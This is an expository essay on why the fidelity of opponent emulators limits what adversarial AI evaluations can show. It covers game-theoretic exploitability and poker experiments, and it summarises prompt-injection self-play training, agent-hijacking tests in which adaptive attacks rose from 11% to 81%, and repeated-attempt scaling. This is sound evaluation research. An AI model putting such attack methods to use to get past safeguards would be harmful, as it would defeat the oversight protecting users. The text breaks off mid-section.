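# How the fidelity of learned opponent models limits what adversarial evaluations can show

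## Opponent emulators and the claims they are used to support

An adversarial evaluation measures how an AI system performs when an opponent works against it, such as a rival player, an intruder on a network, or a person trying to extract forbidden output from a chatbot. Evaluators can rarely test against the real opponent, so they use a stand-in, and the choice of stand-in can decide the result. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far above human level, reached that strength by playing against itself. Yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports training an adversary that beats KataGo in more than 97% of games but loses to human amateurs. It is therefore unclear how far a result against one opponent carries over to the opponents a system will meet outside the test.

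An adversarial evaluation has a *tested system*, whose strength, robustness or safety the evaluators want to measure, and an *intended opponent*, the real attacker or population of attackers that the conclusion is about. An *emulator* is anything that takes the intended opponent's place in the test, and its *fidelity* is how closely it matches that opponent.

Much of the remaining vocabulary comes from the armed forces and computer security. According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, American war games set "blue teams" against enemy "red teams". Computer security borrowed the term. The glossary entry *red team* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines one as a group authorised to "emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities". In AI, the term is used more loosely for people or programs that attack a system on behalf of its owner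 or an evaluator to find its failures. Security teams often practise in a *cyber range*. *Cyber Ranges*, from the US government's cybersecurity education programme, NICE, describes this as an interactive simulation of an organisation's network and tools, connected to a simulated internet, where people can attack and defend safely and legally.

### Five kinds of emulator

The simplest emulator is a fixed script, written before the test begins. The CAGE Challenges, public competitions for programs that defend a simulated office network, rely on scripts. Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) entered the second edition and analysed it in *Beyond CAGE*. One of its scripted attackers starts with full knowledge of the network and follows a fixed path through it, while another has to discover the network as it goes. A script runs the same way every time, and *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity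 in Enterprise Environments* (2026) credits this with making the results of different defensive set-ups comparable at all. But a script can only do what its writer included, and most scripts include no real response to the defender.

The script writer's smaller choices also affect scores. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) modified the standard attacker from the fourth CAGE edition. They kept its list of possible actions but changed how often it chose each one and which machines it returned to, so that it gained full control sooner and spent more time doing damage. The average penalty rose from 187 points to 1,116 for one well-known defender and from 136 to 843 for another. By comparison, first and second place on the competition's leaderboard are less than five points apart. The two defenders kept their order, so in this case the script mattered more for estimating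 losses than for choosing between defenders.

A model can learn to imitate real opponents when records of their behaviour exist. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) trained nine versions of a chess model named Maia to predict the next move a person would make, each on 12 million online games between players in one narrow band of skill. The best version predicted about 53% of moves correctly, compared with 46% for the best ordinary chess engine in the comparison. An imitator can reproduce only what the record contains. Chess records show the moves players chose but not their thinking about later moves, and Maia picks its moves without looking ahead. Records of attacks also cover only past defences, so they contain little about how the same attackers would respond to a new one.

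A model can be trained to win without such a record, using only a goal and many attempts. In a recent example, *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's model of the same name to carry out prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that an AI system will read. The attacker earns a reward when its target follows the instructions, and the targets earn one for resisting and finishing their own task. Both sides train at the same time. This is a broad form of *self-play*, which strictly means learning by playing copies or earlier versions of oneself. On scenarios from a 2025 red-teaming competition, GPT-Red found more working attacks than the human contestants.

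This kind of training rewards only success, so nothing pushes the attacker to behave like real criminals. Wallace and colleagues had to add automatic checks that reject attacks no realistic adversary could carry out. An attacker trained against a single, fixed system under test, as in the Go case, is a *learned exploiter*.

A language model can also play an opponent on instruction, working from a written description and its general training. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the security firm Alias Robotics, gave one model the public profiles of five state-linked hacking groups and ran it against AI defenders in two cyber ranges. In the ten runs on a simulated company network, 55% to 80% of the techniques the model used appeared in the profile of the group it was playing. In eight of those runs, it also used the defender's management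 software to attack the network, a technique that none of the profiles describes. Balassone and colleagues stress that the match with the profiles is close enough to mislead an investigator. The shared habit is more worrying for anyone who wants five different test opponents, because it comes from the underlying model rather than the assigned role.

Models that play non-adversarial roles also imitate people imperfectly. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 language models playing customers of an automated service agent with 451 people playing the same customers. The models were more cooperative and more uniform than the people, volunteered complete information early, and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often with them. On a scale of resemblance from 0 to 100, the best model scored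 76, while separate groups of people scored about 93 when compared with one another. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

Human role-players can improvise and draw on experience that no profile records, but they are few, have little time and follow someone else's brief. CSET points out that a company organising a red team first predicts what harms its model might cause, and that this prediction shapes who joins the team and which scenarios they try. The testers may not resemble ordinary users or highly skilled attackers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that the results depend on the testers' skill and that red-teaming regularly misses failures before release. Even the 451 people in the customer study were paid to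 play a written part and did not actually need to rebook a flight.

### Four parts of fidelity

The fidelity of these emulators has at least four parts. An emulator may match the intended opponent in behaviour (the actions it takes), skill (how well those actions work), adaptation to the defence it faces, or access and budget (what it can see and how many attempts it gets). A close match on one part guarantees little about the others, so the emulators are hard to rank from least to most faithful.

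Chess shows most clearly that a model can predict players' moves without matching their skill. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) report in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that the strongest Maia model predicts more than half the moves of players rated in the 1900s, yet plays hundreds of rating points below them. The weakest Maia models, by contrast, appear to outplay the people they imitate when they consistently choose the likeliest move, because averaging over many players removes individual players' blunders. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report a stronger version of this effect in *Transcendence*, where a chess model sometimes outperformed every player in its training data.

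Matching a player's skill does not ensure matching their behaviour. Chess sites weaken their engines by limiting how far ahead they search, which gives people of most levels a fair game. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that such engines chose the human move only 33% to 41% of the time, and that even the weakened versions predicted strong players better than weak ones. Skill and predictive accuracy can improve together, though. Jacob and colleagues added a small amount of look-ahead to the strongest Maia model while keeping its play close to its human-like habits. It became stronger, and the share of human moves it predicted correctly rose slightly, from 53.2% to 54.3%.

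*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, describes tests of an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The strongest attack already in the public test suite succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model on one sample of tasks and tried them on tasks they had set aside. The best succeeded 81% of the time. An evaluator who used only the public suite would have accurately measured the threat from an attacker who never reacts, but greatly underestimated the threat from an *adaptive attacker*, one who changes method in response to the defence.

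The attack budget alone can also change the result. When CAISI tried attacks with five different goals 25 times each instead of once, average success rose from 57% to 80%. Access is harder to quantify, and emulators often have more of it than a real attacker would. The CAGE script that starts with a full map of the network has more information than most intruders would on arrival, though it still cannot change its plan. GPT-Red can query its target only a limited number of times, but during training it often receives the probabilities the target assigned to each piece of text, which an outsider attacking a commercial product would seldom have.

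All of this affects how to read an *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts or attack goals that a judge counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate has a definite meaning only when the evaluation specifies the attacker's goals, the attacker's resources and information, the test for success, and the rule for combining attempts. Wallace and colleagues count a scenario as a success if at least one attack in it works, whereas CAISI's 11% and 81% come from single attempts. Comparing such figures is like comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another, an analogy from Chouldechova and colleagues.

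### Two kinds of claim

People use these tests to support two kinds of claim. A *worst-case claim* is about how badly the tested system does against the most damaging opponent the rules allow. An *expected-outcome claim* is about how it does on average against the opponents it will meet. A bank might want the worst-case claim before letting an AI agent move money, and the expected-outcome claim when it budgets for fraud.

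A test against an emulator bears differently on the worst-case and expected-outcome claims. Suppose *L*(*a*) is the tested system's average loss against opponent *a*. The worst-case claim concerns the largest value of *L*(*a*) over all permitted opponents, and the expected-outcome claim concerns the average of *L*(*a*), weighted by how often the system will face each opponent. A test against an emulator *e* gives an estimate of *L*(*e*). If *e* is a permitted opponent, the worst-case loss is at least *L*(*e*), so a high estimate is evidence that the worst-case loss is high, but a low estimate doesn't show that it is low. *L*(*e*) may also be higher or lower than the average loss, and determining which requires knowledge of the real opponents.

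That knowledge has to cover variation as well as typical cases. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimated how often models give harmful answers, using 25 rewordings of harmful queries. Rewording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one query was a poor guide to behaviour after release. Estimates over many queries, however, gave a good approximation of the risk on new ones.

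### What a successful or a failed attack shows

According to CSET, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. One successful attack is enough to prove a weakness, provided that the attack stayed within the permitted access and the judge scored it correctly. It does not show whether the intended opponent would ever find the weakness. A failed attack shows only that this attacker did not succeed with this budget.

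Clean results still have some value as evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much they support claims about a rate of harm. If a model gives harmful answers to either 1 in 100 or 1 in 200 prompts of some kind, and 520 prompts produce none, the result shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. Even a single failure would favour the lower rate, since about five would be expected at the higher one. If the two possible rates are instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same clean result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3, and a single failure would be stronger evidence for the higher rate than the clean result is for the lower one. A benchmark of ordinary size can therefore support a claim of safety for common harms, but it hardly changes the odds for rare and catastrophic ones. The calculation treats the prompts as roughly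 independent, and applying its result to real use assumes that they resemble what real users and attackers will send, which is again the problem of fidelity.

Kaur extends the reasoning to attackers that adapt. The value of a failed attack as evidence depends on the gap between how often the attacker breaks unsafe systems and how often it breaks acceptable ones. In Kaur's example, if an attacker breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed attack multiplies the odds that the system is acceptable by nine. If the attacker breaks 90% of both, a failed attack leaves those odds unchanged. A high attack success rate is therefore a poor measure of how much reassurance a failed attack should give.

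For these reasons, a weak emulator is sometimes the right one. A model that makes the same kinds of mistakes as casual chess players is better than a champion engine for predicting how a chess program will fare against them. A strong opponent that plays unlike humans, such as the Go adversary, would give a badly wrong forecast, but it is useful for a worst-case claim because any legal win counts, however strange. Results that support one kind of claim can mislead when used for the other. CAISI's 81% shows a serious weakness, but it does not mean that 81% of real attacks on that model would have succeeded. Similarly, a clean record against realistic but unskilled attackers is almost no evidence that a model would withstand a determined expert.

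Evaluators cannot assume that a stronger emulator will underestimate a system's average performance or that a weaker one will overestimate it. Wolk and colleagues tested their network defenders against an attacker that was absent from training and less efficient than the training attackers, and the defenders' overall performance fell. Within a single benchmark, Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers made the service agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones.

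## What theory says a result against one opponent implies

The rules of a game define what an opponent may do and how much each outcome is worth, so a worst-case claim can be exact. Game theorists have worked out what follows from a result against a single opponent, mainly for two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's loss is the other's gain. The same reasoning applies in a weaker form to attacks on chatbots and computer networks, where evaluators know less about what opponents might do.

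### Best responses and exploitability

A *strategy* is a complete plan for playing a game, and it may include choosing moves at random with fixed probabilities. The average loss against an opponent, written *L*(*a*) in the previous section, becomes *L*(*s*, *a*) here, because it also depends on the system's strategy *s*. A *best response* to *s* is an opponent strategy that makes this loss as large as possible. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the system the same average loss, called the value of the game. It is the smallest loss the system can guarantee whatever the opponent does:

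*V* = minₛ maxₐ *L*(*s*, *a*)

*Exploitability* is how much worse than this the system does against a best response:

*E*(*s*) = maxₐ *L*(*s*, *a*) − *V*

It is zero if *s* belongs to an equilibrium and positive otherwise.

In chess or poker the two seats differ, because one player moves first, so a system needs a strategy for each. *NashConv* is the sum of a best response's gains over both seats:

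NashConv = *E*₁(*s*₁) + *E*₂(*s*₂) = maxₐ *L*₁(*s*₁, *a*) + maxₐ *L*₂(*s*₂, *a*)

The value cancels on the right-hand side because one seat wins what the other loses under perfect play. Researchers can therefore compute NashConv for a game that nobody has solved, provided they can compute best responses. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) divides NashConv by the number of players and calls the result exploitability, whereas *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) uses that name for the undivided sum. In a two-player game, the same system can therefore have twice the exploitability under the second definition as under the first.

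### Why one opponent gives only a lower bound

No opponent can do better than a best response. Define the shortfall *D*(*s*, *a*) as the loss a best response would cause minus the loss that opponent *a* causes. It follows that:

*L*(*s*, *a*) − *V* = *E*(*s*) − *D*(*s*, *a*)

The left side is what an evaluator measures, and the shortfall is never negative, so the measurement is a lower bound on exploitability.

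Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, derive the same identity for image classifiers, where an attacker makes small changes to a picture to produce a wrong label. They call the shortfall the model's "obscurity" to that attacker. They also point out that an average over randomly chosen test pictures is an unbiased estimate of average performance, whereas the loss measured against one attacker systematically underestimates the worst case. More attempts by the same attacker reduce the random error but not the shortfall. If a new defence lowers the measured loss, it may have removed weaknesses or only made them harder for that attacker to find.

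Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to show all of this exactly. Suppose a system plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%, and each round is worth one point to the winner. The value of the game is zero, since either player can break even on average by choosing the three moves equally often. Three simple emulators give three different verdicts on this system:

| Emulator | Emulator's average gain per round | Shortfall | Apparent verdict on the system |
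|---|---|---|---|
| Always scissors | −0.25 | 0.50 | It wins |
| Always rock | 0 | 0.25 | It breaks even |
| Always paper | +0.25 | 0 | It loses |

The scissors player beats paper in a quarter of rounds and loses to rock in half of them, so it averages −0.25 per round. Only the paper player is a best response, so the system's exploitability is 0.25 (and its NashConv is 0.5, because the two seats are identical). Each result is correct for the opponent used. If the real opponents nearly always play scissors, the first emulator gives the best estimate of the expected outcome but the worst estimate of exploitability.

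A more skilful emulator would not necessarily help. A perfect player, who mixes the three moves equally, also breaks even with this system. As Timbers and colleagues note, a perfect player ties even with an opponent who always plays rock. A player using an equilibrium strategy is protected from exploitation but does not try to exploit anyone else. In Leduc poker, a simplified six-card version of poker, they found that a near-perfect player won only about 30% of what could be won from a weak opponent.

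Exploiting a particular system requires a search aimed at that system. Once the system's strategy is fixed, its opponent faces a single-player problem, to which Timbers and colleagues apply ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). The learned exploiter gives only a lower bound on how exploitable the system is, because training may stop short of a best response. Researchers have measured this gap in games small enough for exact calculation.

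### What exploitability leaves out

Exploitability does not measure how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues compare a chess program that always resigns with a strong one that loses to a single clever line of play. A best response beats both every time, so both have the maximum exploitability. Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring strength by how much training an exploiter needs. *Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength* (Davis, Burch and Bowling, 2014) similarly compares a player who loses heavily whenever the opponent opens with a certain move with one who loses as heavily, but only to one complete strategy. An opponent who has to learn during play is much more likely to discover the first weakness.

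Davis and colleagues also cite evidence that exploitability poorly predicts ordinary results. In a 2009 experiment, Waugh played a pool of Leduc poker strategies against one another. The correlation between exploitability and final ranking was only 0.15 when average winnings decided the ranking, and 0.30 when the worst remaining strategy dropped out in each round. At the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the winner of one event was more exploitable than three of the programs it defeated. So even an exact worst-case figure can be nearly useless for supporting a claim about expected outcomes, at least among opponents who aren't trying to exploit a particular player.

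Their remedy is to test a strategy against a series of increasingly strong responders, from a fixed player up to a best response. Some of these responders know exactly how the system plays and choose the most damaging strategy from a limited repertoire. The loss to such a responder is an upper limit on the loss to any other opponent with the same repertoire, because an opponent who misjudges the system cannot choose a more damaging strategy.

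This is probably the most useful form of worst-case claim outside games. An evaluator can't list every possible attack on a chatbot but can describe a class of attackers by their tools, access and number of attempts. The upper limit holds only if the search within that class is complete, which is seldom true of a search by human testers or a trained model. The value *V* is also usually unknown, because nobody knows how well a perfect chatbot would resist while staying useful. Evaluators then report the loss itself rather than exploitability.

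### Cycles and the choice of opponents

Results against a shared opponent do not settle which of two systems would do better against someone else, because of *non-transitivity*, where A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives a real example from Go, involving a program called Zen and two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one using the network that judges positions and the other using the network that proposes moves. The position-judging version beat the move-proposing version in 70% of games, the move-proposing version beat Zen in all of them, and Zen beat the position-judging version in 60%. An evaluator with only Zen as an emulator would have ranked the move-proposing version higher, even though it lost most of its games against the position-judging version.

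Ratings hide such cycles. The Elo system, familiar from chess, gives each player one number *r* and predicts the probability that player *i* beats player *j* from the difference:

1 / (1 + 10^((*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ)/400))

Elo gives rock, paper and scissors the same rating, so it predicts a 50% chance of winning in matches whose results are certain. In the Go example, it predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

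Ratings also depend on who else is in the pool. Balduzzi and colleagues construct three players where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each about 99% of the time, so all three have the same average win rate. They then add an exact copy of C. Although no one plays any differently, A's average win rate against the other three players falls to about 34%, while B's rises to about 66%.

Test suites can have the same fault by accident. For example, Balassone and colleagues had one language model play five hacking groups, so an average over the groups may count some of the model's own habits five times. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the system appears to win by 0.20 points a round against a pool of nine scissors players and one paper player, and to lose by the same amount if the proportions are reversed.

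Balduzzi and colleagues propose *Nash averaging* to remove the effect of copies. It treats the choice of player as a game, finds the equilibrium that spreads its weight as evenly as possible, and scores every player against that mixture. In the example with two copies of C, A and B each get a third of the weight, each copy gets a sixth, and all the players get the same score. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that the method depends on a diverse pool and takes an adversarial view that may not suit every purpose. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) reports counter-intuitive results from its resistance to copies. The method is also unsuited to forecasting ordinary use, because its weights depend on the structure of the game and not on how common each opponent is.

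It is less clear how much cycling real games contain. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. The players in the proof use their early moves to encode their identities, look up which of them is supposed to win, and then win or lose on purpose. Hardly anyone would play like this, so the theorem shows that enormous cycles exist, but not how often they matter.

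To study more ordinary play, Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about a thousand programs per game, mostly search programs of varying depth. They found the most cycling at middling levels of skill and much less among the strongest and weakest players, a pattern they compare to a spinning top. *JiangJun* (2023) finds the same pattern across rating levels in xiangqi, or Chinese chess. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games are often transitive even where Elo's predictions fail, because Elo can rank players correctly while the gaps between their ratings give the wrong win rates.

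The Go adversary from the previous section forms a cycle with KataGo and human amateurs, even though KataGo is far above human strength. This is a reason for caution about trusting comparisons between very strong systems more than those between average ones, as the spinning top alone would suggest. Samples of ordinary search programs are unlikely to contain such an opponent, because it was trained against one specific target.

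### How far an expected score can be off

A claim about the expected outcome needs an emulator that behaves like the intended opponent, and the *total variation distance* between them limits the error. This distance is the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any one event. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no outcomes in common.

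The limit comes from comparing two games, one in which the tested system plays the emulator and one in which it plays the intended opponent. The random choices in the two games can be linked so that the games match as often as possible. If the total variation distance between the distributions of complete games is *d*, the best linking makes the two games identical with probability 1 − *d*. Identical games have identical scores, and otherwise the scores differ by at most the full score range *R*. The average scores against the two opponents therefore differ by at most *R* × *d*.

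In practice, an evaluator is more likely to know how closely an emulator matches single moves. Suppose that at every move, in every situation that can arise, the two opponents' choices differ by a total variation distance of at most *ε*. As long as the linked games have matched so far, they match at the next move with probability at least 1 − *ε*. They stay identical through *T* moves with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*T*, which gives:

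difference in average score ≤ *R* × (1 − (1 − *ε*)^*T*)

If the emulator differs from the real opponent by 5% at each of 20 moves, a system's average scores against the two may differ by up to 1 − 0.95^20, or about 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. A system that averages 0.90 against the emulator could therefore average anything from 0.26 to 1 against the real opponent. To lower the limit to 0.05 over 20 moves, the emulator would have to match the opponent to within about 0.26% at every move.

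*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) applies the same reasoning to how errors in a model of an environment, which for the tested system includes the opponent, affect estimated scores. Older versions of the result in effect add up the errors from each step, so they soon count more than 100% of the probability as wrong. Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the real and modelled processes still share, which can shrink towards zero but never below it.

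How much the newer formula improves on the older one depends on how the score builds up. If a system can earn up to one point at each of 20 steps, the newer formula limits the error to about 7.2 points, compared with 9.5 under the older one. Over 100 steps, the limits are about 80 and 248, and the older formula's limit is more than double the highest possible score of 100. The newer limit for 20 steps is 36% of the maximum score, compared with 64% when the whole score depends on the final result, because the early points come before the two games have had much chance to diverge.

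Better mathematics alone cannot tighten the limit further. Lobel and Parr prove this with a simple case that is easy to restate in terms of opponents. If an emulator never makes a certain winning move and the real opponent makes it 5% of the time at each turn, then over 20 turns the system survives every game against the emulator but only 36% of games against the real opponent. This is exactly the gap that the formula allows. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further gains must come from how developers train simulators.

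The error can be small even when the limit is loose, because the formula covers the case where every difference in behaviour affects the score, and most differences don't. For example, two chess players who prefer different openings may play almost entirely different games yet beat the same system equally often. The formula is most useful for short interactions with few possible moves and plenty of data on the real opponent.

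This limit is often uninformative for language models. Two people asking for the same thing seldom type the same words, so the distance between their exact messages is close to 1 and the limit equals the whole score range. Grouping messages into types reduces the distance, but the formula then holds only if the tested system responds the same way to every message of a type. The tail-risk study in the previous section found that rewording had an effect, which suggests that this condition often fails.

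The distance is also hard to estimate. If people choose at random between two good moves, a model with exactly the right probabilities will still guess wrong half the time. Maia's 53% accuracy in predicting people's chess moves therefore does not mean that its behaviour differs from theirs by 47%. The model also has to match real opponents in situations that the tested system creates, including any that past opponents never faced.

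Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a limit in the other direction, a minimum error that no analysis of the test results can avoid. The proof considers a model that fails only on trigger inputs, which are rare in testing but common in use, such as snow for a self-driving car tested mostly in dry weather. Suppose triggers make up 1 in 10,000 test inputs and half of real ones, and always cause a failure. A thousand random tests have about a 90% chance of containing no trigger. If this model and a safe one are equally likely beforehand, Srivastava's formula implies that any estimate of the real failure rate from those tests will be off by at least 0.11 on average. This is a worst case because it assumes that the two models behave identically on all other inputs, but it suggests the practical remedy of finding out what real inputs look like before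 running more tests.

### Counting attempts

Even a perfectly faithful emulator leaves some uncertainty, because evaluators can run only a limited number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. When all *n* fail, the 95% upper limit on *p* is the value that makes this probability 5%, which is about 3/*n*. With no successes in 300 attempts, the upper limit is about 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this approximation to surgeons who reported operations without complications, and advised using it for more than 30 cases.

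That limit applies only to attacks from the same source, and a different attacker might succeed half the time against the same system. The rule also doesn't cover an attacker who learns from each failure, because that attacker's chance of success changes between attempts.

The attempts must also be independent. If 300 attempts are ten slight variations on each of 30 attacks, and the variations always succeed or fail together, they count as only 30 attempts and the upper limit is nearly 10%. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises this problem with eleven tests of whether a model understands its own situation, and counts only about three as distinct. It also notes that safety engineers typically ask for failure probabilities around one in a billion where a system could cause severe harm. By the rule of 3/*n*, showing that by testing alone would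 take about three billion clean attempts.

Repeated attempts raise a separate problem. Suppose an evaluator tries one attack on each of many targets, such as different forbidden requests, and 25% succeed. The success rate after 25 tries per target depends on how that 25% is distributed. As Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, set out, a target that breaks with probability *p* on each independent try breaks at least once in *k* tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the overall rate is the average of this over all targets. The same one-try result can therefore lead to very different totals:

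| How targets respond to a single try | Success after 1 try | Success after 25 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every target breaks a quarter of the time | 25% | 99.9% |
| Half break half the time, the rest never | 25% | 50% |
| A quarter always break, the rest never | 25% | 25% |

For a given average success rate on a single attempt, repeated attempts help an attacker most when all targets are equally hard, and don't help at all when each target either always breaks or never does. The first and last rows show these extremes. If the targets had been equally hard and the attempts independent, CAISI's average after 25 attempts would have been almost 100% rather than 80%.

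Most real sets of targets probably lie between these extremes, and the hardest targets in a set then determine how quickly the share still unbroken falls with more tries. If the targets' one-try rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, about 1 in 26 targets is still unbroken after 25 tries. If every target has a rate of 50%, only about 1 in 33 million is, although the average one-try rate is the same. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the general rule that when the number of very hard targets follows a power law, the share still unbroken after many tries does too, and it falls much more slowly than the chance that any single target stays unbroken.

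Evaluators who want to predict the effect of a larger budget therefore need a success rate for each target, and rates near zero are hard to measure. A target that an attacker breaks on 5% of tries has about a 28% chance of surviving 25 tries, and if it does, it looks the same as a target that never breaks. Over 250 tries, the 5% target would almost certainly break at least once.

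## Experiments in games where the worst case can be computed

When an attack fails, an evaluator rarely knows how much better another attacker could have done. In small enough games, however, a computer can work out the exact best response to a system. Researchers can then measure how far any weaker opponent falls short of that best response, and check whether match results, the usual way to compare game-playing programs, agree with exploitability.

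### Match results and exact exploitability

*Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) showed how to calculate a program's exact worst case in heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Poker researchers had long assumed this was out of reach. The game has about 9 × 10^17 states, so one pass through them would take ten years at three billion states per second. The paper's method takes just over a day on 72 processors, without approximating anything. The largest saving comes from grouping positions by what both players can see. The tested program can't see its opponent's cards, so it behaves the same way whichever of up to 1,326 hands the opponent holds, and the calculation looks up that behaviour only once.

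They measured exploitability in milliblinds per hand, where a milliblind is a thousandth of the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. A player who always folds loses 750 on this scale, and a strong professional aims to win at least 50. The calculation covered seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition:

| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
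|---|---|---|
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 | 141 |
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 | 135 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| GS6 | −37 | 318 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Rockhopper, the event winner mentioned earlier, was more exploitable than three of the programs it defeated. The four programs that lost least to Rockhopper had losses within 8 milliblinds per hand of one another, but their exploitability ranged from 135 to 399. PULPO, the most exploitable of the four, won a separate event that rewarded total winnings against all entrants. Its designers had accepted greater exploitability to win more against weak opponents. The matches did reveal the weakest entrant, since Littlerock both lost the most and was the most exploitable. However, Johanson and colleagues doubt that an opponent could win even 135 milliblinds per hand from the best of these programs without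 knowing its complete strategy in advance.

Match results and exploitability agreed better in a larger experiment. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) calculated exploitability exactly in five games: Liar's Dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Over 7,000 training runs, they compared seven ways of training a player. The methods that produced the least exploitable players also matched or beat the others head to head. This is compatible with the poker result, because several of the seven methods were far behind the rest on both measures, whereas the leading poker programs were nearly tied. Matches seem to separate good players from very poor ones more reliably than they rank good players by exploitability.

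The poker calculations also exposed a problem with training. Developers computed their strategies in a simplified version of poker that treats similar hands as identical. As training went on, exploitability kept falling in the simplified game, but in real poker it fell quickly and then began a slow, steady rise. A developer who measured progress only in the simplified game would have kept training while the program got worse. *NashDreamer* (2026) avoids this error by reporting exploitability in the true game, although its agent learns its own model of the game.

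### A simple exploiter for no-limit poker

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount they have, and the game has more than 10^160 decision points, too many for anyone to compute an exact best response. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced a substitute called *local best response*, which takes little computation but needs access to the tested program's strategy.

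The method starts by treating every hand the program could hold as equally likely. After each of the program's actions, it updates those probabilities based on how often the program would take that action with each hand. On its own turn, it chooses the action with the highest expected winnings, assuming that both players will then check or call to the end unless the program folds immediately. Although the method looks only one action ahead, it plays by the rules of poker, so its average winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

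The bound was far larger than the margins between top programs. In the 2016 competition, the winning margin in every match among the top three programs was under 24 milliblinds per hand. The test included two of those three, Slumbot and Act1, and two earlier competition programs named Hyperborean. All four lost more than 3,000 milliblinds per hand to local best response, over four times what they would have lost by folding every hand.

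The amount depended heavily on how Lisý and Bowling set up the exploiter. They gave it 56 bet sizes and ran it in two ways, either betting from the first round or only checking and calling until the third of the four betting rounds:

| Tested program | Bets from the first round | Waits until the third round |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot | 763 | 3,763 |
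| Act1 | 2,429 | 3,302 |

Waiting helped because the exploiter is greedy. If it can bet early, it bets large sums before the play has revealed much about the opponent's cards, or makes the opponent fold while the pot is still small. The ranking also depended on the setting, with Act1 looking the most exploitable of the four in one and the least in the other. Lisý and Bowling conclude that Act1 was the least exploitable, although Slumbot had beaten it in the competition. That conclusion is uncertain because the figures are only lower bounds on exploitability.

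Lisý and Bowling built a program that distinguished every possible hand but considered only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. Against this program, an exact best response limited to the same four actions wins 90 milliblinds per hand, while local best response with the same limit lost 536. When local best response could use all 56 bet sizes, it won 2,403, so an evaluator who had seen only the loss might have wrongly concluded that the program was very hard to beat. The exact figure of 90 was a correct worst case for the restricted set of opponents, but it gave almost no indication of how much opponents with more bet sizes could win.

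### Calibrating a learned exploiter

Local best response depends on a rule of thumb about poker, so it does not transfer easily to other games. Timbers and colleagues replaced the rule with a neural network that learns how much each position is worth, and tested the new method in games where they knew the exact worst case.

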